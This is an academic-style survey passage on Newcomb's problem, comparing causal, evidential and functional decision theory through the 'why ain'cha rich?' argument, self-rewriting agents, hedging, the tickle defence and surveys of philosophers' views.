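Yudkowsky supports the third premise by considering what the predictor rewards. He grants that one being might reward people for having a particular gene, whatever they chose, and that another might reward only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. Both would favour some agents unfairly. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that decision. A two-boxer who envies a one-boxer therefore envies only a choice, so he advises the two-boxer to "just do the act you envy".

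Yudkowsky also raises the stakes by imagining that your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether you would still take both boxes because it was "reasonable". But a convinced two-boxer thinks that leaving a serum behind cannot improve the daughter's chances, so the higher stakes give them more reason to take both. Yudkowsky says that his essay is not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

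The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price put the argument more formally in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). They argue that one-boxing has the higher average return and that everyone can see this, so it foreseeably does better. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that it is rational to use a strategy that everyone knows will do better on average, even if it is irrational according to CDT.

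In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells objects to putting the argument in terms of expected returns. An act's expected return equals its value under EDT, so anyone who rejects EDT already denies that rational agents maximise it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers are richer supposedly because they choose well. This version again depends on the third premise.

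### Lewis's reply

David Lewis, a two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor has arranged for irrationality to be "richly pre-rewarded". He added the "pre-" because the money is in place before anyone chooses, so the irrational choice does not cause the reward. Most two-boxers face an empty opaque box, so $1,000 was the most they could have got.

James Joyce, another defender of CDT, imagines a psychologist who pays $1,000,000 into the bank accounts of people he expects to refuse $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000 and misses out on the million that Irene, who refuses, receives. In the passage Yudkowsky quotes, Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she still thinks she was right to take the $1,000, whether or not the psychologist expected her to refuse it.

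Wells supports the reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue gets rich even though he leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack, then one-boxers get rich because of that property, much as Blue gets rich because of his eyes.

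Eye colour has nothing to do with how Blue decides, whereas the neural property presumably has a lot to do with how one-boxers decide, and this difference matters to Yudkowsky. Blue also knows the colour of his eyes, so he learns nothing new about the box from his choice, and under EDT he should take both. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can therefore agree that Blue is foolish. But Lewis's reply requires only that the contents of the box be settled before the choice, as they are in both problems.

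Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers face a 99% accurate predictor:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead of one-boxers among people with a full box, and also among people with an empty one. But averaged over everyone, one-boxers are $979,000 ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Yudkowsky and Ahmed compare everyone who made one choice with everyone who made the other, while Lewis compares people who had the same boxes in front of them.

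Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert one-boxers. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, but regretfully concluded that one-boxers can deny this without contradicting themselves. As Wells explains, if followers of EDT were certain that a choice would be richly rewarded in advance, EDT would recommend it, and they would no longer consider it irrational. So in a single decision, EDT can hardly fail a test of how rich its followers expect to be on average, because it recommends whichever choice scores best on that test.

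### Whether two-boxers had a chance at the million

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls Lewis's reply the "opportunity defence" and tests it against a thought experiment from the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon named Black wants Jones to vote for Obama. He has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that always appears a few seconds before Jones would choose to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such cases typically hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

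Ahmed turns this into a version of Newcomb's problem in two steps:

- Black no longer interferes with Jones. If the chip detects the pattern, he reprograms the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press the McCain button, but he has no opportunity to press it and have a vote for McCain recorded.
- The machine now pays money instead of recording votes. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. The McCain button corresponds to one-boxing and the Obama button to two-boxing.

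By the same reasoning, Jones can press the McCain button but has no opportunity to press it without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones has an opportunity to get the million, so if he presses the other button and gets $1,000, he can't complain that he never had a chance at more.

A defender of CDT can reply that the pattern did not appear, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed the McCain button. Ahmed concedes that in this sense Jones had no opportunity to get the million. But in the same sense Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original story, since Black was not interfering. The defender must therefore give up the usual verdict that Jones had no such opportunity, which may be acceptable to someone with no stake in the debate about free will.

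Ahmed also cites William MacAskill's moral version of Newcomb's problem. The opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both, even if they protest that they couldn't have saved the children. Many readers will probably agree, but they may be blaming the person for being the kind of agent who takes the gum, and a two-boxer can also regret being that kind of agent.

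### Whether a two-boxer has an intelligible aim

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues for one-boxing by examining the aims of someone who has decided to take both boxes but has not yet done so. It concludes that they can only be trying to get more than they would if they took one box. They can't be trying to get the most money, because they expect to get a million if they take one box and only $1,000 if they take both. Nor can they be trying to get at least $1,000, because they expect one-boxing to bring that too.

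According to the paper, an aim that can only be stated in terms of what would happen cannot justify an action without a further aim stated in terms of what will happen. Suppose a negotiator wants only to make more money than a rival would in the same position. If she believes the rival would make $1,000,000, she has the further aim of making more than $1,000,000, which justifies working for a $2,000,000 deal over accepting an easy $900,000.

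Someone who has decided to two-box now believes that the opaque box is empty, and so that they would get nothing if they took only that box. The corresponding plain aim is to get more than nothing. But they still believe that if they do take only that box, they will find a million, so this aim doesn't favour two-boxing. The paper concludes that nothing justifies their choice.

As the paper acknowledges, a two-boxer can reject the principle about aims. Lewis had already described the disagreement in similar terms, with one-boxers moved by what will happen if they take one box and two-boxers by what would happen if they did. Under the principle, only the one-boxer's kind of reason can settle the choice, so someone who isn't already inclined to one-box has little reason to accept it. The principle also wouldn't support one-boxing if both boxes were transparent, because a person who can see that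 the million is missing aims to leave with $1,000 rather than nothing.

### When the evidential agent ends up poorer

Wells thinks wealth can be evidence of good choices if everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed. He describes a box that contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, depending on the toss of a fair coin. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Agents who pay end up poorer, and the obvious explanation is that they chose badly.

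He then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor foresees whether the agent will pay for it and sets the light accordingly:

| | Predicts the agent will take it for free | Predicts the agent will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Coin toss decides |
| Bill in the box | Coin toss decides | Light off |

The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Suppose that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, for a gain of $3,000. If the light is on and the agent takes the box for free, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, so the average gain is

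2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667.

If the light is off, an agent who pays has a 1/3 chance of getting the cheque and loses $3,667 on average, while one who takes the box for free is certain to lose $4,000. EDT therefore recommends paying whether the light is on or off. CDT never recommends paying, because it costs $3,000 and doesn't change what is in the box.

Eva follows EDT and knows that if she sees the light, she will pay for the box and lose $2,000 on average. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and takes the box for free. Casey follows CDT, looks at the light and also takes the box for free. Casey gains $1,000 a month on average and Eva loses $1,000. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice.

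Eva and Casey have equal chances of a cheque, because the coin toss doesn't depend on what either will do. But the light is on three quarters of the time for agents who take the box for free and only a quarter of the time for agents who pay. Whether the light is on or off, those who pay do $333 better on average than those who don't, yet overall they lose $2,000 while the others gain $1,000. Newcomb's problem involves the same kind of reversal. Wells can reply that the light is worth nothing in itself and that agents who pay end up $3,000 behind agents who don't when their boxes have the same contents.

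A more serious doubt is that Eva, before deciding whether to look, can't rely on herself to take the box for free afterwards, as Casey can. If Eva could give binding instructions to someone else, she would look, have them take the box for free and average $1,000, the same as Casey. Wells replies that neither of them can bind herself, so this inability cannot explain why Eva does worse. But they differ in what they can expect their later selves to do.

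In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not presented a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He distinguishes four problems that Wells's example could generate and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them. According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed's complaint is that Eva and Casey start with different evidence about what they will do later, so the comparison is not like for like.

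Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If the difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also makes the original argument against CDT unfair. This seems right, but it doesn't show that EDT is irrational. Wells counts Eva's later choice against EDT. The predictor left Casey's box empty because it foresaw that she would follow CDT, so a one-boxer can similarly count the prediction against CDT.

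Weatherson also offers a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint. A player sees a coin toss and announces "up" or "down", and a demon who has not seen the coin guesses how it landed. The demon has already predicted the player's plan for heads and for tails, with near-perfect accuracy. After heads, every plausible theory recommends "up". After tails, the player's expected payoffs (in units of utility) are:

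| Tails | Demon predicted "up" | Demon predicted "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Player says "up" | 34 | 40 |
| Player says "down" | 22 | 44 |

The demon will almost certainly have predicted correctly, so EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends "down". But a player who says "up" after heads and "down" after tails reveals how the coin landed. The demon then guesses correctly in both cases, and the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT compares the sums of the rows, 74 and 66, and recommends "up". A player who follows it says "up" either way, so the demon can't tell how the coin landed and has to guess at random. The player gets 40 or 400 after heads and 40 or 28 after tails, an average of 127.

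Suppose we replace the payoff of 400 with x. The average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x)/4, which is more than 42 only if x is more than 60. But x is a payoff after heads, when the two theories agree about what to do, so changing it can reverse which theory's followers are richer without changing what either theory recommends. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT cannot coherently use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. He leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can.

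Gallow is also reluctant to judge agents by how much wealth they have. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer decides that the sign of rationality is instead how much wealth agents create in the long run.

### Greene's experiments on decision theories

Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that EDT isn't vindicated by its followers getting richer in Newcomb's problem, because their success does not generalise. If both boxes are transparent, someone who follows EDT will take both whatever they see, because the choice gives no new evidence about the contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out, so followers of EDT end up as poor as followers of CDT.

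Wells calculates that, with a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential agent would pay up to $799,000 not to see inside the opaque box. One-boxing without looking is worth $900,000, while looking leads the agent to two-box and is worth $101,000. Someone who looks and still takes only the opaque box does better than either, because the predictor usually fills it for them. Wells calls this choice insane, since everyone can see the extra $1,000. Greene notes that many seemingly intelligent people in fields related to AI consider it rational.

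Greene proposes to test decision theories much as pharmacologists test drugs, by changing one thing, holding other causes fixed and measuring the result. If we change only the agent's act, after the contents of the boxes are set, two-boxing produces $1,000 more. If we change the agent's decision theory before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing produce far more money. Greene thinks the dispute is about which of these to change. His experiments are thought experiments, so their results follow from how the problem is described.

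Greene sets three conditions for a fair test of an ideal decision theory. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate, and their rewards must not depend directly on which theory they follow. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who takes a flu drug would not show that the drug is useless. Newcomb's problem meets the third condition because the predictor rewards an expected choice, whatever theory led to it. For the same reason, Greene rejects the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality.

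Greene's test doesn't reward agents for avoiding every choice that is evidence of a bad outcome. One of his examples resembles Nozick's story of the gene. In it, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so people who follow a theory that advises against smoking give up the pleasure without lowering their risk of cancer. Greene also excludes cases in which the prediction was made before the agent was born, because the agent's theory then can't affect what is in the box.

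A two-boxer can accept all these results and still say that Greene has shown only that some theories are profitable to follow. Greene answers that it would be odd if rationality were a handicap once we had removed differences in ability, belief and luck. He doesn't claim to have found a theory that always wins, and he suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

### Does defining intelligence as success settle the matter?

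Yudkowsky defines rationality, not intelligence, as winning. Someone who extends the definition to intelligence still has to decide how to compare agents. Suppose Eva takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while Casey takes both and gets only $1,000. If their boxes had been swapped, Casey would have made $1,001,000 and Eva nothing, which suggests that Casey is better at getting money out of a given pair of boxes. But if both play new games against a 99% accurate predictor, Eva will average $979,000 more per game than Casey.

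New games are probably the more natural test of intelligence, because people usually think of intelligence as a lasting trait. But by that test Blue is also more intelligent than Green, unless we exclude rewards for eye colour as a head start. We would then have to decide whether a favourable prediction is a head start too, which is what Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about. We would also have to choose the games, and that choice can affect the result. Making both boxes transparent removes Eva's advantage, and in Weatherson's game, reducing one payoff from 400 to 50 would put EDT ahead of Gallow's theory.

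Defining intelligence as success therefore moves the dispute to which comparison of agents is fair. It also makes the hypothesis less informative, because it is close to a tautology that agents who are good at getting what they want tend to win competitions for it. The definition would still leave open whether skill at drawing correct conclusions makes anyone more likely to take one box.

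## Checking whether better reasoning leads to one answer

An agent that reasons well enough should eventually find any mistake in its decision rule. There are arguments that a highly capable agent that examined its own rule would move toward one-boxing, that it would move toward two-boxing, and that it would have no reason to change.

### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

CDT gives an agent a reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor examines it, as in the earlier example of an agent with a day's warning. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) applies this to an AI system that can rewrite its own code. If the predictor is perfect, a system that follows CDT expects $1,000,000 from rewriting itself to one-box and $1,000 from leaving its code alone. Yudkowsky calls a decision rule "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent that follows it would rather follow a different one.

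CDT does not recommend becoming a one-boxer in every case, though. Suppose that on Monday the agent learns that one predictor examined it on Sunday and another will examine it on Tuesday. Both are 99% accurate, and the agent will face both pairs of boxes on Wednesday. Compared with making no change, CDT values two possible rewrites as follows:

| New rule | Game with Sunday's predictor | Game with Tuesday's predictor | Total |
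|---|---|---|---|
| One-box in both games | −$1,000 | +$979,000 | +$978,000 |
| One-box only with Tuesday's predictor | $0 | +$979,000 | +$979,000 |

The agent can still affect what Tuesday's predictor finds, but Sunday's predictor has already filled its box or left it empty. According to CDT, one-boxing in Sunday's game therefore only gives up $1,000. So the agent adopts a rule that depends on the date: it one-boxes if the predictor examines it after the rewrite and two-boxes if the predictor examined it before. Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT* uses its title as the name for an agent with such a rule. If Sunday's predictor was accurate, it foresaw the two-boxing and left the box empty.

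Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find that CDT's advice depends on timing in the same way in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a CDT agent can rewrite itself before someone copies it, the copy will inherit the change, so CDT recommends a rewrite that makes both cooperate. If the agent can rewrite itself only after it is copied, CDT recommends leaving the code alone, because a rewrite would no longer affect the copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

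An old copy of the code can therefore remain a weakness. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI agent and prepares a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the code shows that the agent would pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. An agent that would do this is safe, because the researcher can work out from the old code that it would refuse. But a CDT agent would not rewrite itself, because doing so can't change the code the researcher is reading, and if the virus is released, paying will cost $50 million less than refusing. They calculate that a CDT agent might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

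*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats this as a sign that CDT is wrong, because a correct theory should recommend its own use. It reports that two defenders of CDT, Burgess and Joyce, instead accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky describes another defence, which is that committing to one box before the prediction loses the visible $1,000 but causes the million to be there, while choosing one box afterwards only loses the $1,000, so CDT gives different advice in the two cases. He objects that a good predictor treats people who decide early and people who decide at the last moment alike, so both get the same money. A defender of CDT will answer that only the early deciders caused the million to be there, which is the same disagreement that Lewis had with one-boxers.

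Yudkowsky acknowledges that wanting a different decision rule doesn't always mean your current rule is bad. If a mind-reading being threatened to kill your daughter unless you chose between two boxes by alphabetical order, you would have good reason to become someone who chooses that way. This would not discredit weighing consequences. He considers Newcomb's problem fairer because its predictor responds only to what you choose.

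Agents that follow EDT have their own reasons to commit themselves in advance. In Yudkowsky's example, Newcomb's Soda, chance decides which of two sodas each person drinks. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and comes with no prize. Anyone who then eats vanilla ice cream earns $1,000. Among earlier participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. When the time comes to pick an ice cream, EDT gives

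V(chocolate) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

Before the agent drinks anything, however, committing to a flavour gives no evidence about which soda it will get. Under EDT, chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so an agent that plans ahead commits to vanilla.

CDT and EDT agents with foresight therefore agree in more cases. Both take one box from predictors who haven't examined them yet and eat vanilla after sodas they haven't drunk yet. They still disagree about predictions made before they changed their rules. An EDT agent also takes one box from Sunday's predictor, because doing so is evidence that the box is full.

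CDT might recommend one-boxing even with Sunday's predictor if the agent suspects that it is the predictor's simulation. According to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), one-boxing inside the simulation is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing, while outside it one-boxing is worth $1,000 less. An agent that cares about its real counterpart's winnings should then one-box if it puts the chance that it is the simulation above 1 in 1,001. The paper also suggests that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. This is harder to accept, because an agent has little reason to think it might be a prediction based on a questionnaire.

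### Hedging between decision theories

An agent may understand both theories perfectly and still be unsure which is right. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that it should then hedge, which can mean acting on the theory it considers less likely if much more is at stake on that theory. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under EDT and $1,000 less under CDT. Let e be the agent's credence in EDT (its probability that EDT is correct), and suppose that the rest of its credence goes to CDT. If the agent weights each difference by its credence, one-boxing comes out ahead when

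e × $979,000 > (1 − e) × $1,000,

which simplifies to e > 0.00102, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99.8% sure of CDT should take one box.

The credence in EDT needed to favour one-boxing depends heavily on the sums in the boxes. At 99% accuracy, it equals the visible sum divided by $980,000. With $490,000 in the transparent box, it rises to 50%. With $980,000, the two choices are equally good under EDT, so even a slight credence in CDT favours taking both boxes.

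One argument for hedging is that intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. In MacAskill's moral version of Newcomb's problem, most people would probably leave the stick of gum behind. Suppose instead that the visible box holds a million doses of a life-saving drug, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses and a stick of gum. With a perfect predictor, EDT still recommends taking one box, for the sake of the gum. MacAskill and colleagues think intuition now favours taking both boxes, because under CDT a million lives are at stake.

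They apply the wager mainly to altruists. Suppose the visible box holds one life-saving dose and the opaque box holds ten or none. In expectation, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives than two-boxing under EDT and one fewer under CDT, so an altruist needs about 10% credence in EDT to favour one-boxing. But many other people, including people in the distant future, may face similar choices and reason in similar ways. One-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too and save more lives, which counts in its favour under EDT but not under CDT, because the agent's choice doesn't affect theirs. If one-boxing raised the probability that each of them one-boxes by one percentage point, about 1,025 such people would be enough for an altruist with only 1% credence in EDT to favour one-boxing.

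These calculations add a quantity from one theory to a quantity from another, and philosophers dispute whether that makes sense. The same problem arises in ethics, where someone torn between a theory that counts lives saved and one that forbids pushing a man off a bridge to save five others has no obvious way to say how many lives the prohibition is worth. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT both take the agent's values as given and differ only in the probabilities they use, so a million dollars, or a life, is worth the same under both.

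A critic might suspect that this common scale favours EDT, much as a common scale can favour total utilitarianism over average utilitarianism. The total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by the average. If we scale the two views to agree about a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of a billion people the total view almost always outweighs the average view, because it counts a benefit to everyone as a billion times larger. MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which EDT has the lower stakes. One box holds $10,000, another holds $20,000 or nothing, and you give whatever you take to a good charity. Your evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, will choose as you do, and gives whatever he gets to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by $10,000, but under EDT the twin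 reduces the advantage of one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800.

This shows that the scale doesn't always favour EDT, but not that a dollar of expected good news should count for as much as a dollar the agent expects to cause. A follower of CDT may say that only the second is at stake. In an infinite universe, how the two compare might not matter. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the stakes under EDT could then grow without limit, so that any credence in EDT above zero would be enough to favour acting on it. But their argument requires a principle for comparing infinite worlds, and they concede that the one they use conflicts with another very plausible principle.

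They also leave open whether anyone ought to hedge. An agent could simply act on the theory it finds most likely. If it hedges instead, it needs a second-order theory of how to hedge, and it may be uncertain about that theory too, which leads to a third and so on without end. A hedging agent also doesn't endorse one-boxing in the sense the hypothesis requires. It may be almost sure that two-boxing is rational under the correct theory, and it would go back to two-boxing if better reasoning removed its last doubts about CDT.

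### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Better self-knowledge might lead followers of EDT to take both boxes. The argument began as an answer to the smoking lesion, the case in Greene's experiments where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. It is a standard counterexample to EDT, which seems to advise smokers to give up a harmless pleasure. Yudkowsky prefers an example with chewing gum, because real smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection:

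| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 95% of people who chew gum have the gene, compared with 5% of people who don't. Then about 85% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of those who don't, so chewing gum is evidence of a higher risk of death. CDT still recommends chewing gum, because gum lowers the risk with or without the gene.

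According to the "tickle" defence, EDT recommends gum as well. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, or tickle, that they can notice before they decide what to do about it. Suppose that 90% of people who feel the craving have the gene, whether or not they give in. For someone who feels it, the risk of death is

with gum: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

without gum: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2%.

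The craving is the bad news, and chewing adds nothing to it.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains how Eells and Jeffrey extended this defence to Newcomb's problem. Nobody feels a craving when the opaque box is full, so Eells's argument for two-boxing, mentioned earlier, instead uses a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. Once the agent knows this fact, its choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. Jeffrey thought the agent reaches this point at the end of deliberation, when it has the beliefs and desires it will act on.

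Skyrms objected that deliberation may never get there. Let the gap be the difference between the agent's probability that the million is there if it takes one box and its probability if it takes both. EDT favours one box when the gap multiplied by $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which requires a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points. Skyrms assumed that an agent becomes more inclined toward whichever act it currently values more, and that the gap closes as it becomes certain of either choice. For illustration, suppose that the gap is 80 points when the agent is evenly undecided and shrinks smoothly from there:

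| Agent's probability of taking both boxes | Gap in percentage points | What EDT favours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | One box, by $799,000 |
| 10% | 28.8 | One box, by $287,000 |
| 1% | 3.2 | One box, by about $30,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | Both boxes, by about $680 |

An undecided agent leans increasingly toward one box until its probability of taking both is about 0.03%, where the two options have equal value. If it leaned any further, two-boxing would look better and it would start leaning back toward both boxes. Skyrms describes such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". In this example, only an agent that starts out more than 99.9% sure of taking both boxes ends up certain to take them.

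Eells replied that an agent in a hurry to decide would avoid such indecision, but Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT. He questions why a rational agent should stop examining its motives just because two options look equally good. If it continues, the gap keeps closing, whatever the agent is currently inclined to do. Once the gap is below 0.1 points, EDT favours taking both boxes, and the agent moves away from one-boxing until it is certain to two-box. Huttegger finds that a large class of models leads to this result from almost any starting point.

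His argument applies to agents that act with what he calls integrity, meaning that their choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and the decision rule they accept. If an agent instead believes that the predictor knows something about the agent's decision-making that the agent could never discover by reflection, the gap may remain. Very little hidden knowledge is enough to make EDT favour one box, because it does so whenever the gap exceeds a tenth of a percentage point. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could never face a Newcomb problem, but he thought that decision theory should also advise agents who fall short of this. Huttegger answers that a comparison between theories should use the best version of each. Lewis's partly rational agents also matter to the hypothesis, which concerns what happens as agents become better reasoners, even while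 they are far from perfect.

If Huttegger is right, self-knowledge makes followers of EDT more likely to take both boxes, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Followers of FDT would still take one box, because their reason for doing so doesn't depend on what the choice is evidence of.

### Two faultless reasoners who disagree

Suppose that Eva and Casey, the followers of EDT and CDT from Wells's example, have unlimited computing power. They care only about money, and they agree about how accurate the predictor is and what causes what. Each can work out what either theory recommends, so both would answer every capability question on DTBench correctly. Eva foresees that she will take one box, so she expects the million to be there, while Casey expects an empty box. But each knows that in the other's place she would have the other's expectation. It is hard to see what further calculation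 could change either of their minds. If neither has made an error, decision theory and reasoning ability can vary independently.

A plan that foreseeably loses money might count as an error. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on a book by Ahmed, discusses the principle that nobody should make a sequence of choices they know will leave them worse off than some alternative. Ahmed gives a modified Newcomb's problem in which the player must also bet on whether the predictor foresaw their choice. A player who follows CDT in this problem violates the principle.

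EDT has a similar weakness. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and can perfectly predict what the agent will do. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

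Eva and Casey can calculate such losses in advance, and each might pay to commit herself beforehand. But neither has to conclude that her choice was wrong when she made it. The losses are evidence of an error only to someone who already judges decision rules by whole plans rather than by single choices.

A mistake about logic would be more damaging. Soares and Fallenstein point out that when two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma, one can't cooperate while the other defects. A player using CDT compares its options while holding the copy's action fixed, so one of the outcomes it considers is impossible. Casey can notice this without giving up CDT, and reply that any deterministic agent has to consider acts it will not perform, and that the dispute is about what to hold fixed when it does so. Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory of this kind of reasoning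 exists yet, and they don't expect self-improving agents to arrive at one by default. An agent has reason to get better at what it is already trying to do, which for Casey means finding the act with the best causal consequences.

This resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant agent might want only paperclips, and no fact about the world would require it to want something else. If decision rules are like goals in this respect, Casey could keep getting more intelligent and still take both boxes.

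However, agents with different goals, such as making paperclips and collecting stamps, need not disagree about anything. Eva and Casey want the same thing but disagree about how a rational agent should pursue it. If that question has a correct answer, at least one of them is mistaken, and a better reasoner might discover the mistake, as mathematicians sometimes find errors in accepted proofs.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* rejects this reply, arguing that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. Another post, *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, suggests that even goals can be irrational. Its example, from Derek Parfit, is a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, and so prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. The post argues that if he were fully rational, he would start to care about all days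 equally. If intelligence can correct a goal like his, it can presumably correct a decision rule too.

A correct answer would not necessarily favour one-boxing, because the correct theory might be CDT. An agent with the wrong theory might also see no reason to investigate. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book from the year 10,000 that costs $5 and contains a convincing proof of the correct decision theory. An agent that is unsure which theory is right has good reason to buy it before making an important choice. But if Eva judges everything by EDT, she expects to take one box whether or not she buys the book, so she sees no reason to spend the $5. Casey, if he judges everything by CDT, sees no reason either, because he expects to take both boxes regardless. Greater reasoning ability may therefore do little to change the choices of agents that never doubt their own theory.

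The example of Eva and Casey shows at most that faultless reasoning is compatible with either rule. The hypothesis is about a tendency, so it could be true even if some brilliant agents always took both boxes. Unlike Eva and Casey, most people don't start out with a fixed decision theory. They form a view from their intuitions about particular cases and the arguments they hear, and reasoning ability could affect which of those they find convincing.

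## Reading the evidence from people

If good reasoners tend to find the case for one-boxing more convincing, they should one-box more often than poor reasoners. But much of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have more often asked people with different training for their views than measured how well those people reason.

### Opinion among philosophers

In 2009, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked philosophers and students whether they would take one box or two. Carl Shulman's post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares their answers with those from a 2012 survey of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where Yudkowsky has posted many essays.

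| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer | Two-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% | 70% |
| LessWrong | 1,183 | 61.4% | 6.6% | 32.0% | 10% |

Both answers are more common among faculty than among undergraduates because more faculty chose a side, but two-boxing is 15 percentage points more common and one-boxing only 3. If the two groups really held the same views, a gap as large as that between 47% and 60% would occur by chance about one time in 30. The specialists' preference is less certain than it looks, because only 27 of them chose a side. If three of the 19 two-boxers had one-boxed, the specialists would have split almost the same way as faculty in general.

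The obvious explanation is that philosophers learn the arguments and find the case for two boxes stronger. If no undergraduate with an opinion ever changed it, and 18 in every 100 made up their minds on the way to becoming faculty, about 15 of those 18 would have to choose two boxes to match the faculty's answers.

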